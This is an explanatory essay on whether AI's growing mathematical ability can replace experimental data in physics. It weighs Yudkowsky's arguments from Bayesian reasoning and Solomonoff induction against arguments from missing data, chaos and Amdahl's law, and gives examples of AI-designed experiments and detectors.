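# Can mathematical power substitute for experimental data in physics?

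## What theory and experiment each supply

Experimenters and observers measure quantities such as the position of a planet, the mass of an electron, or the bending of light near the Sun. Theorists write down mathematical rules that fit the measurements, then calculate what those rules imply for cases that nobody has measured. Each kind of work needs the other, but it is not obvious in what proportion. A good enough mathematician might need far fewer measurements than physicists have used. Whether this is possible was once a question mainly for philosophers of science, but AI has made it a practical one.

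On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge works for the AI company Anthropic and had help from its model Claude, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and volunteers had confirmed that its final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis rather than a similar statement and had run the proof through several independent checking programs.

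A computer can check a mathematical proof without any experimental data, but a theory in physics can be free of contradiction and still be wrong about the world. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, the journalist Kagan-Kans (2026) writes that physics may not follow the path of mathematics, partly because experiment ties it to the real world.

Physicists disagree about what AI's new mathematical strength will yield. Chua (2026) reports in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* that Matthew Schwartz of Harvard told a meeting in Denver that "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not". Smidt (2026) argues in *Physics Is Different* that AI will become an essential tool but will not "solve" physics, because much of physics is building instruments, taking measurements and deciding which approximations to trust. Sarah Demers, who chairs the physics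 department at Yale, says in Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* that particle physics is changing fastest on the theoretical side, while experimenters are still working out what the tools can do for them. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT suggests a similar pattern across science. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that researchers use AI a great deal, but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

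Some writers on AI go much further than Schwartz and expect a superintelligence to need almost no data. The best-known version of this claim is about a few video frames of a falling apple. Opponents reply that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement nobody has made. Part of the disagreement comes from treating several different things a physicist has to know as if they were one.

### What goes into a prediction

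Using Isaac Newton's theory of gravity to predict where the Earth will be in its orbit six months from now requires four things.

A law is a general mathematical rule for how things behave. In Newton's theory, gravity accelerates a planet towards the Sun at GM/r², where M is the Sun's mass, r is the distance between the two bodies and G is a fixed number. The rule holds for any planet and any star.

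The number G is a free parameter, which means that Newton's theory does not fix its value and somebody has to measure it. It is about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in metric units. Planetary orbits do not reveal G because they depend only on the product of G and the Sun's mass, M, so a smaller G and a proportionally heavier Sun would produce exactly the same motion. Separating the two requires measuring the pull between objects of known mass, as Henry Cavendish did with lead balls in 1798.

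A prediction also requires starting conditions, the particular facts to which the law applies. For an orbit, these are the planet's position and velocity at some moment and the mass of the star. The law does not determine these values, and it allows a planet at any distance from the star, moving at any speed in any direction.

The last ingredient is a calculation, which is short for the Sun and a single planet. The product GM is about 1.327 × 10²⁰ in metric units, and the Earth's distance from the Sun, r, is about 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres. A planet in a circular orbit at that distance moves at the square root of GM/r, or 29.8 kilometres per second, and takes 365 days to go round. Under the same law and with the same GM, a planet that starts at the same distance but moves 10 per cent faster follows an ellipse with a year of about 520 days. If it starts 42 per cent faster, it leaves the Sun for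 good.

Calculations are rarely this easy. For three bodies instead of two, there is no comparably simple general formula, and astronomers have to calculate the motion in small steps. Atoms are similarly difficult. The Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, in principle covers every system of electrons and nuclei, but Smidt notes that physicists can solve it exactly only for hydrogen and must approximate for helium. According to Smidt, universal equations describe almost nothing about particular systems because they apply to everything.

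Of the four ingredients, only the calculation is purely mathematical. Starting conditions have to come from observation, since even someone who knew every law of nature would need to look at the sky to learn where Mars is tonight. Parameters fall in between, because a deeper theory sometimes fixes a number that an older theory left free. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell found that the speed of light follows from two constants that experimenters can measure with electrical equipment. This reduced three numbers that had looked independent to two, which still had to be measured. The dispute over mathematics and data is mostly about laws, and to a lesser extent about parameters.

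### Three jobs that mathematics might do

Mathematics could replace data in three different jobs, and a mind might be superb at one of them and poor at another.

Finding a law means coming up with the right rule as a candidate. Newton had decades of planetary observations to work from when he found the law of gravitation. If mathematical power can substitute for data at this step, a better mathematician could have found the same law from far fewer observations.

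When two or more candidate laws fit all existing observations, a new measurement usually decides between them. Mathematics can take the place of that measurement if it shows that one candidate violates a consistency condition, a requirement that any acceptable theory must meet. For example, the probabilities that a theory assigns to the possible outcomes of an experiment must add up to one, so a theory in which they add up to 1.3 can be ruled out without running the experiment.

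Physicists routinely use calculation instead of measurement to work out what a known law implies in a new situation. For example, engineers can use Newton's laws to calculate a probe's path to Jupiter rather than finding it by trial and error.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) divide the theorist's work similarly in *TheoPhysEval*. They describe the main aim as constructing theories of the physical world. A theorist must then ask the right questions of a theory and turn them into concrete calculations, so a problem with a checkable answer appears only late in the process. They gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems of this kind, and the best agent solved 49, though no agent had yet produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. The score is strong evidence of the agent's ability to work out a theory's consequences, but much weaker evidence of its ability to construct theories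 or ask the right questions of them, because Chandra and colleagues chose problems that known techniques could solve without a new theory.

### Rival laws and the weight of evidence

Choosing between laws is hard because more than one always fits the data. Suppose an astronomer knows of only one planet, the Earth, and treats its orbit as a circle. The astronomer can calculate how strongly the Sun pulls at the Earth's distance from that distance and the length of the year. The pull might weaken in proportion to the distance, its square or its cube. Each rule fits once the astronomer adjusts its free parameter.

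A second planet's orbit can distinguish between possible force laws. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Its year should last about 557 days if the Sun's pull is inversely proportional to distance, 687 days if it follows an inverse-square law, and 848 days if it follows an inverse-cube law. The observed year is 687 days, which matches the inverse-square law.

Philosophers use the term underdetermination for the astronomer's first predicament, in which several theories fit all the available data. The test with Mars reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because an exponent very slightly different from 2 would also pass. In the nineteenth century, astronomers knew that the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns a little faster than Newton's theory predicted, and in 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that an exponent of 2.00000016 would account for the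 difference. Others kept the exponent at 2 and supposed that an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit was pulling on it. Astronomers could not decide between the two ideas from Mercury's motion alone. About a decade later, improved calculations of the Moon's orbit counted against Hall's exponent, so testing it took both better theory and a second body of data.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to keep score in such cases. It needs two quantities. The prior is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. With the prior expressed as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

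odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

The unseen planet can serve as an example, with invented figures. Suppose an astronomer thinks a hidden planet is four times as likely as a fault in Newton's law, perhaps because an earlier anomaly in the orbit of Uranus had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. The odds of a fault in the law are 1 to 4. The astronomer searches the sky near the Sun with a method that would detect the planet nine times out of ten if it existed, and finds nothing. An empty search has a probability of 0.1 if the planet is there and 1 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of a faulty law. The odds of a fault become 10 to 4, a probability of about 71 per cent. A second empty search, if its errors are independent of the first, raises that to 96 per cent.

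A second astronomer, given the same evidence, might have begun by thinking a fault in Newton's law a thousand times less probable than a hidden planet. This astronomer would need three empty searches to reach even odds and a fourth to reach 10 to 1, whereas the first passed even odds after one. The more a prior favours the truth, the fewer measurements are needed. Much of the case for needing little data rests on the hope that a powerful mind would start with a far better prior than human physicists have had. Bayes' rule does not settle whether mathematics alone can provide such a prior.

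The rule also shows what theory and experiment each contribute. The likelihood is the probability of an observation under a theory, and nobody can calculate it until someone has worked out what the theory predicts, so data can go unused for lack of theory. If two theories give the same probability to every observation that anyone can make, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the prior odds never change. More calculation then helps only if it reveals a prediction on which the theories differ, or a contradiction in one of them.

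Measurements also depend on theory. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, detectors register up to thirty million proton collisions every second, far too many to store. Smidt describes how custom electronics keep about one in four thousand within microseconds, before software discards more. Physicists' ideas about which events are interesting therefore shape the data they later study. To guard against hidden bias, the experiments also store a small random sample of the events that the filters would have discarded. Among billions of collisions, a pattern that chance would produce three times in a thousand is bound to appear somewhere, so particle physicists do not announce a discovery until that probability is below one in a million.

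### The laws physicists have now

Two theories together cover nearly everything physicists have measured. One, the Standard Model, is the tested theory of all known particles and forces except gravity. It describes the particles that make up matter, such as electrons and quarks, and three forces: electromagnetism, the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together, and the weak force behind some kinds of radioactivity. It is a quantum theory, so it generally gives the probabilities of different outcomes rather than one certain result. In its original form it has 19 free parameters, including the masses of the electron and the quarks, and the discovery that neutrinos have mass has added at least seven more. The theory does not supply the values of these parameters, so experimenters have to measure them. They know roughly how far the squares of the neutrino masses differ, but they still do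 not know the masses themselves.

General relativity is Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. It says that matter and energy curve space and time, and that planets follow the straightest available paths through the result, rather than being pulled across empty space as in Newton's theory. When motion is slow and gravity is weak, its predictions are so close to Newton's that his law still works as an approximation and gives the right length for the Earth's year. Some of general relativity's predictions could not be tested until much later, when instruments had improved. Einstein predicted in 1916 that accelerating masses would send out ripples in space and time, called gravitational waves. The LIGO observatory in the United States first detected them in 2015, with equipment that, as Smidt explains, registers changes in distance a thousand times smaller than the width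 of a proton.

General relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together. General relativity treats space and time as smooth, with a definite shape at every point, while quantum mechanics describes probabilities and fluctuations. When theorists apply the usual methods of quantum theory to gravity, the calculations give usable answers at low energies but break down at extremely high energies and short distances, such as those in the first moments of the universe or deep inside a black hole. The missing theory that would join the two is called quantum gravity.

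Theorists have several candidate theories of quantum gravity and almost no data with which to choose between them. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on whether AI will affect physicists next, after mathematicians this autumn, points out that observing quantum effects of gravity would require machines far beyond present technology, and that an AI system can produce self-consistent theories that nobody can test.

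## The case that a powerful enough mind needs little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since 2007 that physicists have drawn only a small part of what they could from the data they already have. If so, the lack of data on quantum gravity would matter less. His best-known version of the argument is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008).

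### The alien message

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night, a different star each second starts to become exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, and the changes are evenly spaced only as seen from Earth. Treated as binary digits, the changes form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell. They stop after a month and a half, for a total of 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte.

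After years of work, scientists have two main explanations. The grid could be a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space, or it could encode a cellular automaton, a simple program that updates a grid of cells step by step. Ten years after the first grid, a second arrives, and its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional picture and none of the leading automata. Physicists then work out equations for how the objects move. The third grid gives the first information about acceleration and forces a major revision. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

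The people in the story stand for an AI, and the senders, who think far more slowly, stand for its human makers. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein "did not come within a million light-years" of using sensory data efficiently. He then claims that in real physics, a Bayesian superintelligence (a vastly intelligent mind that reasons by Bayes' rule) watching through a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but it would be "under direct consideration". He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

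Yudkowsky claims that three frames would let the superintelligence find general relativity, not that they would let it choose general relativity over Newton's theory. The blogger titotal disputes even the weaker claim. In the story, too, years of brilliant analysis leave two possible explanations until new data rule one out.

### How much evidence it takes to find a law

Yudkowsky argues for the claim in several essays. *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) opens with a journalist asking Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted general relativity. Einstein replies that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory is correct. Yudkowsky defends this apparent arrogance by arguing that Einstein must already have had strong evidence, or he could not have come up with the right equations.

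The argument measures evidence in bits. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2, which doubles the odds on a hypothesis. If there are 100 million equally likely candidates, the right one needs about 27 bits to reach even odds and another seven to reach a probability of 99 per cent. A test that a wrong candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of passing provides only about 20 bits, and would leave around a hundred wrong candidates.

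*Faster Than Science*, another of the essays, considers the roughly 4 billion equations that take up to 32 bits to write. By Bayes' rule, raising one equation's probability to 10 per cent takes nearly 29 bits of evidence, and raising it from 10 to 90 per cent takes just over six more. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to find the law. Yudkowsky thinks it would be an odd coincidence if Einstein had enough evidence to notice general relativity but too little to be confident of it.

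Another possible explanation for Einstein's success is luck. If enough theorists guess, one may find the right law without adequate evidence, and historians will remember that one. Yudkowsky partly concedes this in *Einstein's Speed* (2008), where he warns that historical accounts favour whoever got to the truth first and that armchair reasoning has often failed. But he argues that there are too many possible theories for chance to explain Einstein's several successes in a row.

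He also has to explain where Einstein's evidence came from, since few observations of gravity conflicted with Newton's theory. He answers that Einstein studied other laws. Special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, had removed absolute speed, and Einstein looked for a theory of gravity that would do the same for acceleration. On this account, the existing laws have a common character, and someone who has learned it can predict the form of the next law without measuring its effects precisely. Einstein still relied on data, but much of it came from the old experiments behind those other laws. Einstein's actual route was less direct than the essay suggests, and in 1913 he published equations that he later abandoned.

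Yudkowsky imagines another Earth on which nobody reasons this way. Its physicists add one correction to Newton's theory to account for Mercury's orbit, and others when they find that clocks run faster at high altitude and that starlight bends. Eventually somebody notices that one simple theory covers all the corrections. The physicists there would insist that no mind could have found it without all those experiments. He thinks human science wastes evidence in a similar way. In *Faster Than Science* he argues that whenever scientists change their minds for a bad reason, such as loyalty to a group, it takes extra evidence to correct them.

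### The formal version

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, turns this reasoning into an exact rule. Observations become a string of bits, and each hypothesis is a computer program that prints such a string. A program k bits long has a prior probability of 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra bit halves it. The rule discards every program whose output doesn't match the observations, then predicts the next bit by combining the predictions of the remaining programs, weighted by their priors.

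Suppose a program of k bits reproduces everything an observer will ever see. The program starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ and never drops out, so the rule gives the true string a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ, however long the string becomes. Whenever the vote goes to the wrong bit, the rule has given the right bit a probability of one half or less, so the probability of the true string at least halves. Since that probability cannot fall below 2⁻ᵏ, the rule makes at most k mistakes, even over an endless series of observations.

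The known laws of physics seem to be short. A program for simulating general relativity might take a few thousand bits, though there is no agreed figure. Writing the Standard Model's 26 or so free parameters to six digits each would take about 520 bits. One uncompressed webcam frame contains several million bits. If even a small fraction of those were relevant, a few frames could in principle single out a law.

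However, no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever print another bit. The length of a law also depends somewhat on the programming language. And the program must reproduce the whole scene, including the apple's shape and the light falling on it, so its k bits cover starting conditions as well as laws.

The limit on mistakes also does not determine when they will happen. Two programs that have printed the same string so far keep the same relative weights. If general relativity takes 10 bits more to write than Newton's law, it stays at about a thousandth of Newton's weight until someone observes something that the two theories predict differently. If it takes 100 bits more, the fraction is below one in 10³⁰. Whether general relativity would be "under direct consideration" after three frames depends partly on this difference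 in length, which Yudkowsky does not estimate.

He accepts that there are limits. One bit of data cannot, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and it gives no information about a quantity it is not correlated with. But he argues that these limits lie far beyond anything humans have achieved. He doubts that even a superintelligence would come close to them, though he says he would not bet on its falling short at very extreme odds.

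### When thinking can replace an experiment

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more practical version of the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They cite Einstein, along with Newton, Kepler and Brahe, as an example of how much a clever person can deduce from limited observations. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the book's online supplement, concedes that experiments would still slow an AI down.

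Yudkowsky and Soares compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to and from the shop and one hour spent inside. Replacing the horse with a car ten times as fast cuts the trip to an hour and 12 minutes, and the hour in the shop becomes the bottleneck. Experiments would be the bottleneck for a very fast mind, but they think such a mind could reduce the time spent on them too. It could notice that old observations already contain the answer, run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right, instead of testing them.

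Their main example from physics concerns choosing between laws. General relativity already explained the drift in Mercury's orbit before astronomers photographed the 1919 eclipse, so they say careful thinkers had no need to wait for the photographs. (They put the wait at eight years, which is correct only if counted from Einstein's incomplete prediction of 1911 rather than the finished theory of 1915.) This is a good argument for taking old data seriously, but it doesn't remove the need for data, since astronomers had spent decades measuring Mercury's orbit.

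### Forecasts by Altman and Schwartz

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made the broadest prediction. In a 2024 essay that Morris (2024) quotes in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, he listed "the discovery of all of physics" among triumphs that would eventually become commonplace. Taken literally, this means finding every law and choosing correctly among the candidates. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* reports his reason, which was that deep learning can learn the rules that produce any body of data. His argument is about learning from data, and he added that the method improves with more data and computing power.

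A year later Altman was more cautious. In an August 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025), Cleo Abram asked him when an AI that knew only the physics of 1899 would arrive at general relativity. Altman asked instead whether a superintelligence could solve high-energy physics by thinking very hard about existing data, without a new particle accelerator. He said nobody knew. He expected some further progress from thought alone, but guessed that big advances would need new machines and experiments.

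In his latest forecast, on 6 December 2026, Altman said that AI could make one year of research worth 100 to 1,000 years of progress, with teams of up to 10,000 agents working on hard problems, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*. He named computing power and institutions as the limits, and noted that a drug discovered in weeks would still have to go through trials. The forecast covers research in general and does not distinguish finding laws from working out their consequences. In November he had shared a paper, written with help from GPT-6 Astra, that claims to give a quantum theory of gravity. Oppenheim (2026) argues in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that the paper does not come close to establishing one.

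In a talk in Denver in March 2026, the Harvard physicist Schwartz predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. He based this on the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the models, which he said was growing roughly tenfold each year. Parameter counts are a crude measure of intelligence, but his forecast does not depend on them alone. Chua reports him saying that physicists working with AI could produce "10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one", and that humans may be no more able to understand a theory of everything than cats are to understand chess. His forecast is mainly about finding laws, and it assumes that a lack of talent has held back progress. *Einstein's Speed* gives some reason to doubt that assumption, because Yudkowsky guessed there that at least six thousand people alive in 2008 had the raw ability to be an Einstein.

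Schwartz's own experience is with working out consequences. He directed Claude through a research calculation that produced a new factorization theorem, which lets physicists split a hard problem about particles into simpler parts. In a passage that Duraisamy (2026) quotes, he estimated that the work, which took two weeks, would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a graduate student. In *Vibe Physics*, he adds that it took more than 110 drafts and that he needed his expertise to catch Claude's errors. Models have improved since then. According to Kagan-Kans, a Turkish physicist reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours, work that had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation.

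*The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic, has gone further and suggested that in about three years AI could write papers as good as those of leading theorists such as Edward Witten. Such papers might propose new laws. But many of Witten's best-known results concern the mathematics of theories that nobody has yet tested, so an AI that matched them would not necessarily show that it could do physics without experiments.

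### What would have to be true

A powerful mind could find the remaining laws from existing observations only if those observations contain evidence about those laws. People who hold this view can point out that physicists have often found old data more informative than they expected, as with Mercury's orbit. Their argument requires this to be true of quantum gravity also.

The undiscovered laws would also have to be short, or similar enough to the known ones for a mind to guess their form. The known laws may be simpler than the rest, because humans were likely to find the simple ones first. A better reason for hope is that some physicists think quantum mechanics and special relativity together leave almost no choice about the form of gravity at low energies. If other laws are as tightly constrained, a good mathematician could start with a very strong prior about their form.

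Even then, the mind has to find the right law among the candidates. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so checking them one by one is hopeless even for a law far shorter than general relativity. A superintelligence would need shortcuts like the ones Einstein used. Greater mathematical ability would help most in finding these shortcuts, and the recent successes of AI in mathematics make it more plausible that a machine could do so.

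A mind that thinks of a law still needs evidence to be confident that it is true. If a superintelligence narrowed quantum gravity to a thousand equally likely theories, ten well-chosen bits of evidence could be enough to pick one out. But if only particle collisions far beyond the reach of any accelerator could provide those bits, the superintelligence would be unable to get even that small amount of data.

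## The case that data set the limit

Particle physicists may already be in that position, with many candidate theories and no way to obtain the few bits of evidence needed to choose one. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei describes them as ingenious but short of the accelerator data that would settle the matter. He doubts that they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, and the same essay predicts radical progress in biology within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving, so he does not generally play down what intelligence can do.

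### Returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He proposes applying the same idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

Amodei names five things that could limit even a very intelligent system. The outside world moves at its own speed, and experiments often have to run one after another because each builds on the last. Data may be missing, in which case "more intelligence does not help". Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Human laws and habits rule out some actions, and the laws of physics rule out others. Amodei discusses particle physics under missing data. The passage is about choosing between candidate physical laws, and it does not suggest that theorists have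 trouble thinking of them.

His point has an exact counterpart in information theory, a theorem called the data-processing inequality. No calculation on a set of data can increase the information the data carry about anything else. So if two theories fit every observation made so far equally well, no analysis of those observations can move the likelihood ratio between them from 1. The theorem does not determine how much of the information in existing data physicists have already extracted, so Yudkowsky could still be right that they have extracted very little.

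Theories of quantum gravity make different predictions, but mostly about effects far too small to see. At the energies of the Large Hadron Collider, quantum effects of gravity should typically change the results of collisions by about one part in 10³⁰. A count of N random events varies by about the square root of N, so physicists would need roughly 10⁶⁰ collisions to notice such a change. At thirty million collisions a second, that would take about 10⁴⁵ years. Better analysis could remove avoidable errors, but not this random variation. The direct alternative, according to Huxiu, is a collider with a radius of hundreds of light years. Some theorists look instead for effects that might build up as light crosses the universe, but this approach also needs data.

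### What physicists said in late 2026

Several physicists made similar arguments after AI's successes in mathematics. In *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026), a Russian translation of a New York Times article, Marcela Carena, executive director of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, says that choosing between theories requires checking them against nature, because a theory can be entirely consistent and still not describe it.

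Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told an interviewer that there are plenty of ideas and that experiments are the problem, Huxiu reports. Karch thinks well enough of AI to run agents around the clock, according to Kagan-Kans, and to have one check an old paper of his for errors every day.

Theorists' output in 2026 offers a rough test of Karch's view. Huxiu reports that they posted about 30 per cent more papers on high-energy theory from January to October than in the same months of 2025, compared with a largest yearly rise of 8 per cent in the previous two decades. Nobody has yet credited AI with a major discovery in physics. If a shortage of calculation had been holding the field back, some of that extra work might have produced one. But ten months is a short time in theoretical physics, and the model that solved 49 of the 50 TheoPhysEval problems came out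 only near the end of that period.

A lack of experiments may also make it harder to train AI to do physics. According to Huxiu, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Kagan-Kans's interview project that AI mastered mathematics and programming first because those subjects have built-in ways to check answers, which training depends on. Daniel Harlow of MIT added that nobody can provide a machine-checked certificate for a theory of quantum gravity. Schwartz thinks this handicap is temporary and expects AI to write whole papers, including most of the creative steps, by the summer of 2027. If he is right, physicists will have many more candidate laws but will still face Carena's difficulty in choosing between them.

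### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a broader argument in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, named after his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that no mind could work out how the body ages by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, because much of the necessary information is not there. Somebody would have to run experiments on living things, which grow and age at their own pace. He therefore disagreed with people who expected a superhuman AI to bring breakthroughs, such as a cure for ageing, soon after it was switched on. He also did not think an AI could deliver fusion power by thinking about past nuclear experiments.

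Biologists studying ageing do not know all the processes involved and have to discover them, whereas fusion researchers know the laws that govern a hot gas of nuclei and electrons. Much of the difficulty in fusion lies in working out what those laws imply inside a particular reactor, and then in building the reactor. More mathematical power could help a good deal with working out the implications. Simulations could replace some test runs if they include everything that matters, but researchers can confirm this only by comparing some simulations with real machines.

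### Limits on prediction

For some systems, even complete knowledge of the laws is not enough to predict their behavior in detail far ahead. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base their argument on chaos, the tendency of small uncertainties in certain systems to grow exponentially. The weather is the standard example. They write that after about ten days a detailed forecast is worse than a guess based on the local climate.

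If the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a millionfold, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend it to about 30 days, and another thousandfold improvement would extend it to about 40. Nobody can keep improving the instruments forever, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents exact knowledge of both the position and the momentum of a particle. In a chaotic system, uncertainty on the scale of atoms can grow until it affects things people can see.

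Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could still do better than humans. Chaotic systems often have predictable averages, just as the climate is more predictable than the weather, and a better mind might find patterns that people have missed. But in some systems even the averages change unpredictably.

This is a strong argument about working out the consequences of laws, because no amount of thinking can replace data on starting conditions. It is much less relevant to finding the laws. Physicists knew the equations governing the atmosphere long before they could forecast the weather a week ahead. Heninger and Johnson do mention one source of error that concerns the laws themselves, which is that a theory can be trusted only in conditions where somebody has tested it.

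### How much faster research could go

Kelly's argument about the pace of experiments can also be put as a formula. Suppose thinking takes up a share s of the time a project needs, and the rest goes on building, measuring and waiting. If thinking becomes instant, the project still takes 1 − s of the original time, so it goes faster by a factor of at most

1/(1 − s)

Faster thinking can make a project at most twice as fast if thinking is half of the work, and at most ten times as fast if it is 90 per cent. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. A mind that thought 100 times faster than people would speed up the two projects by factors of 1.98 and 9.2, so even faster thinking would add little. Altman's forecast of 100 to 1,000 years of progress in a single year would require thinking to make up at least 99 per cent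 of the work for the low figure and 99.9 per cent for the high one, if the rest went no faster than before.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones offers a more detailed model, in which research needs both people and machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The lower the model's parameter θ, the more the weakest tasks hold back the rest. Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which is roughly the typical value an earlier study he co-wrote found across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study compared teams of people, so its estimate may not apply exactly to machines.

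With θ = −1, making a set of tasks infinitely productive speeds up research by at most 1/(1 − s)², where s is now the share of spending that goes on those tasks. A share of 0.5 gives a limit of 4, and a share of 0.9 gives 100. These limits are higher than Amdahl's because a laboratory in Jones's model can move money from the fast tasks to the slow ones. The fast tasks no longer delay the others, which gives a factor of 1/(1 − s), and spending the savings on the slow tasks gives the same factor again. Amdahl's law includes only the first factor, since it measures shares of time and assumes that the slow tasks don't get faster.

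Jones estimates that about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If every machine in research became infinitely productive while people kept their present tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI accounted for only half of the machine tasks, and accelerators and telescopes did not improve, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

Gains become much larger if AI also takes over work that people do now. Jones calculates that infinitely productive machines could speed up progress by a factor of 225 if they took over 90 per cent of human tasks, but only by a factor of 4 if they took over a quarter of them. Both figures assume that laboratory equipment also becomes infinitely productive. If the equipment did not improve and took a third of the budget, progress in the same model could speed up by a factor of at most 9, even if AI did everything else instantly. Jones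 expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics enormously and particle physics perhaps only modestly.

He supports this with an example from his own field. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast.

However, both formulas assume that researchers will need the same experiments, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to spend less time on them. If thinking is half of a project and better thinking also makes four-fifths of the experimental work unnecessary, the limit rises from 2 to 10. Whether a superintelligence could save that much depends on how much the existing data already reveal, which can't be calculated from a formula for the speed of research. Faster research also can't settle a choice between two theories if the only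 experiment that could distinguish them is impossible.

### Using intelligence to get better data

Amodei himself gives the main reply to the data view. He rejects the idea that real-world data limit progress so tightly that greater intelligence would add very little, as well as the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in days. He thinks these bottlenecks limit intelligence at first, but that over time it "routes around" them, for instance by inventing new kinds of experiment or building the larger accelerator.

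Amodei's best evidence comes from biology, where he thinks a few discoveries, many of them techniques for measuring or altering living things, have driven more than half of all progress. Biologists have known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The delay over CRISPR suggests that ideas can be scarcer than data. It is less clear that particle physics has similar shortcuts, and the only one Amodei mentions is building an accelerator faster.

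In other parts of physics, computers have already designed useful experiments. The University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments* describes how Mario Krenn, then a student there, could not find an arrangement of laboratory equipment that would produce the quantum effects his group wanted. He wrote a program to search for one, ran it overnight and had a proposed solution the next morning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) dates the task to March 2014 and explains that the program added each useful arrangement it found to its set of components for building more complicated ones. Physicists in Vienna later built one of the program's designs and used it to entangle three photons in a more complex way than anyone had before.

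Gravitational-wave detectors are a more ambitious case. LIGO splits a laser beam between two four-kilometre arms and compares the light that returns. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by slightly different amounts. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better layouts in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; final version 2025). They represented possible detectors as a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. One grid could represent a vast number of layouts, since a mirror that lets all the light through has no effect. The smallest grid had up to 187 adjustable numbers. A program called Urania varied these numbers, tested the results in a simulator and kept the improvements, subject to practical limits such as the power of the light striking a mirror. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

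Krenn and colleagues compared the new designs with LIGO Voyager, a proposed next-generation detector, after optimising its settings for the same targets. More than 50 of the designs were more sensitive, and the largest gain was between 2.2 and 5.3 times, depending on the target. A modest gain in sensitivity can produce much more data, because a detector that is twice as sensitive can detect the same event from twice as far away and so covers eight times the volume of space. For the signals that follow a collision between two neutron stars, they calculated an average gain of 4.1 times, which could mean nearly 70 times as many detections.

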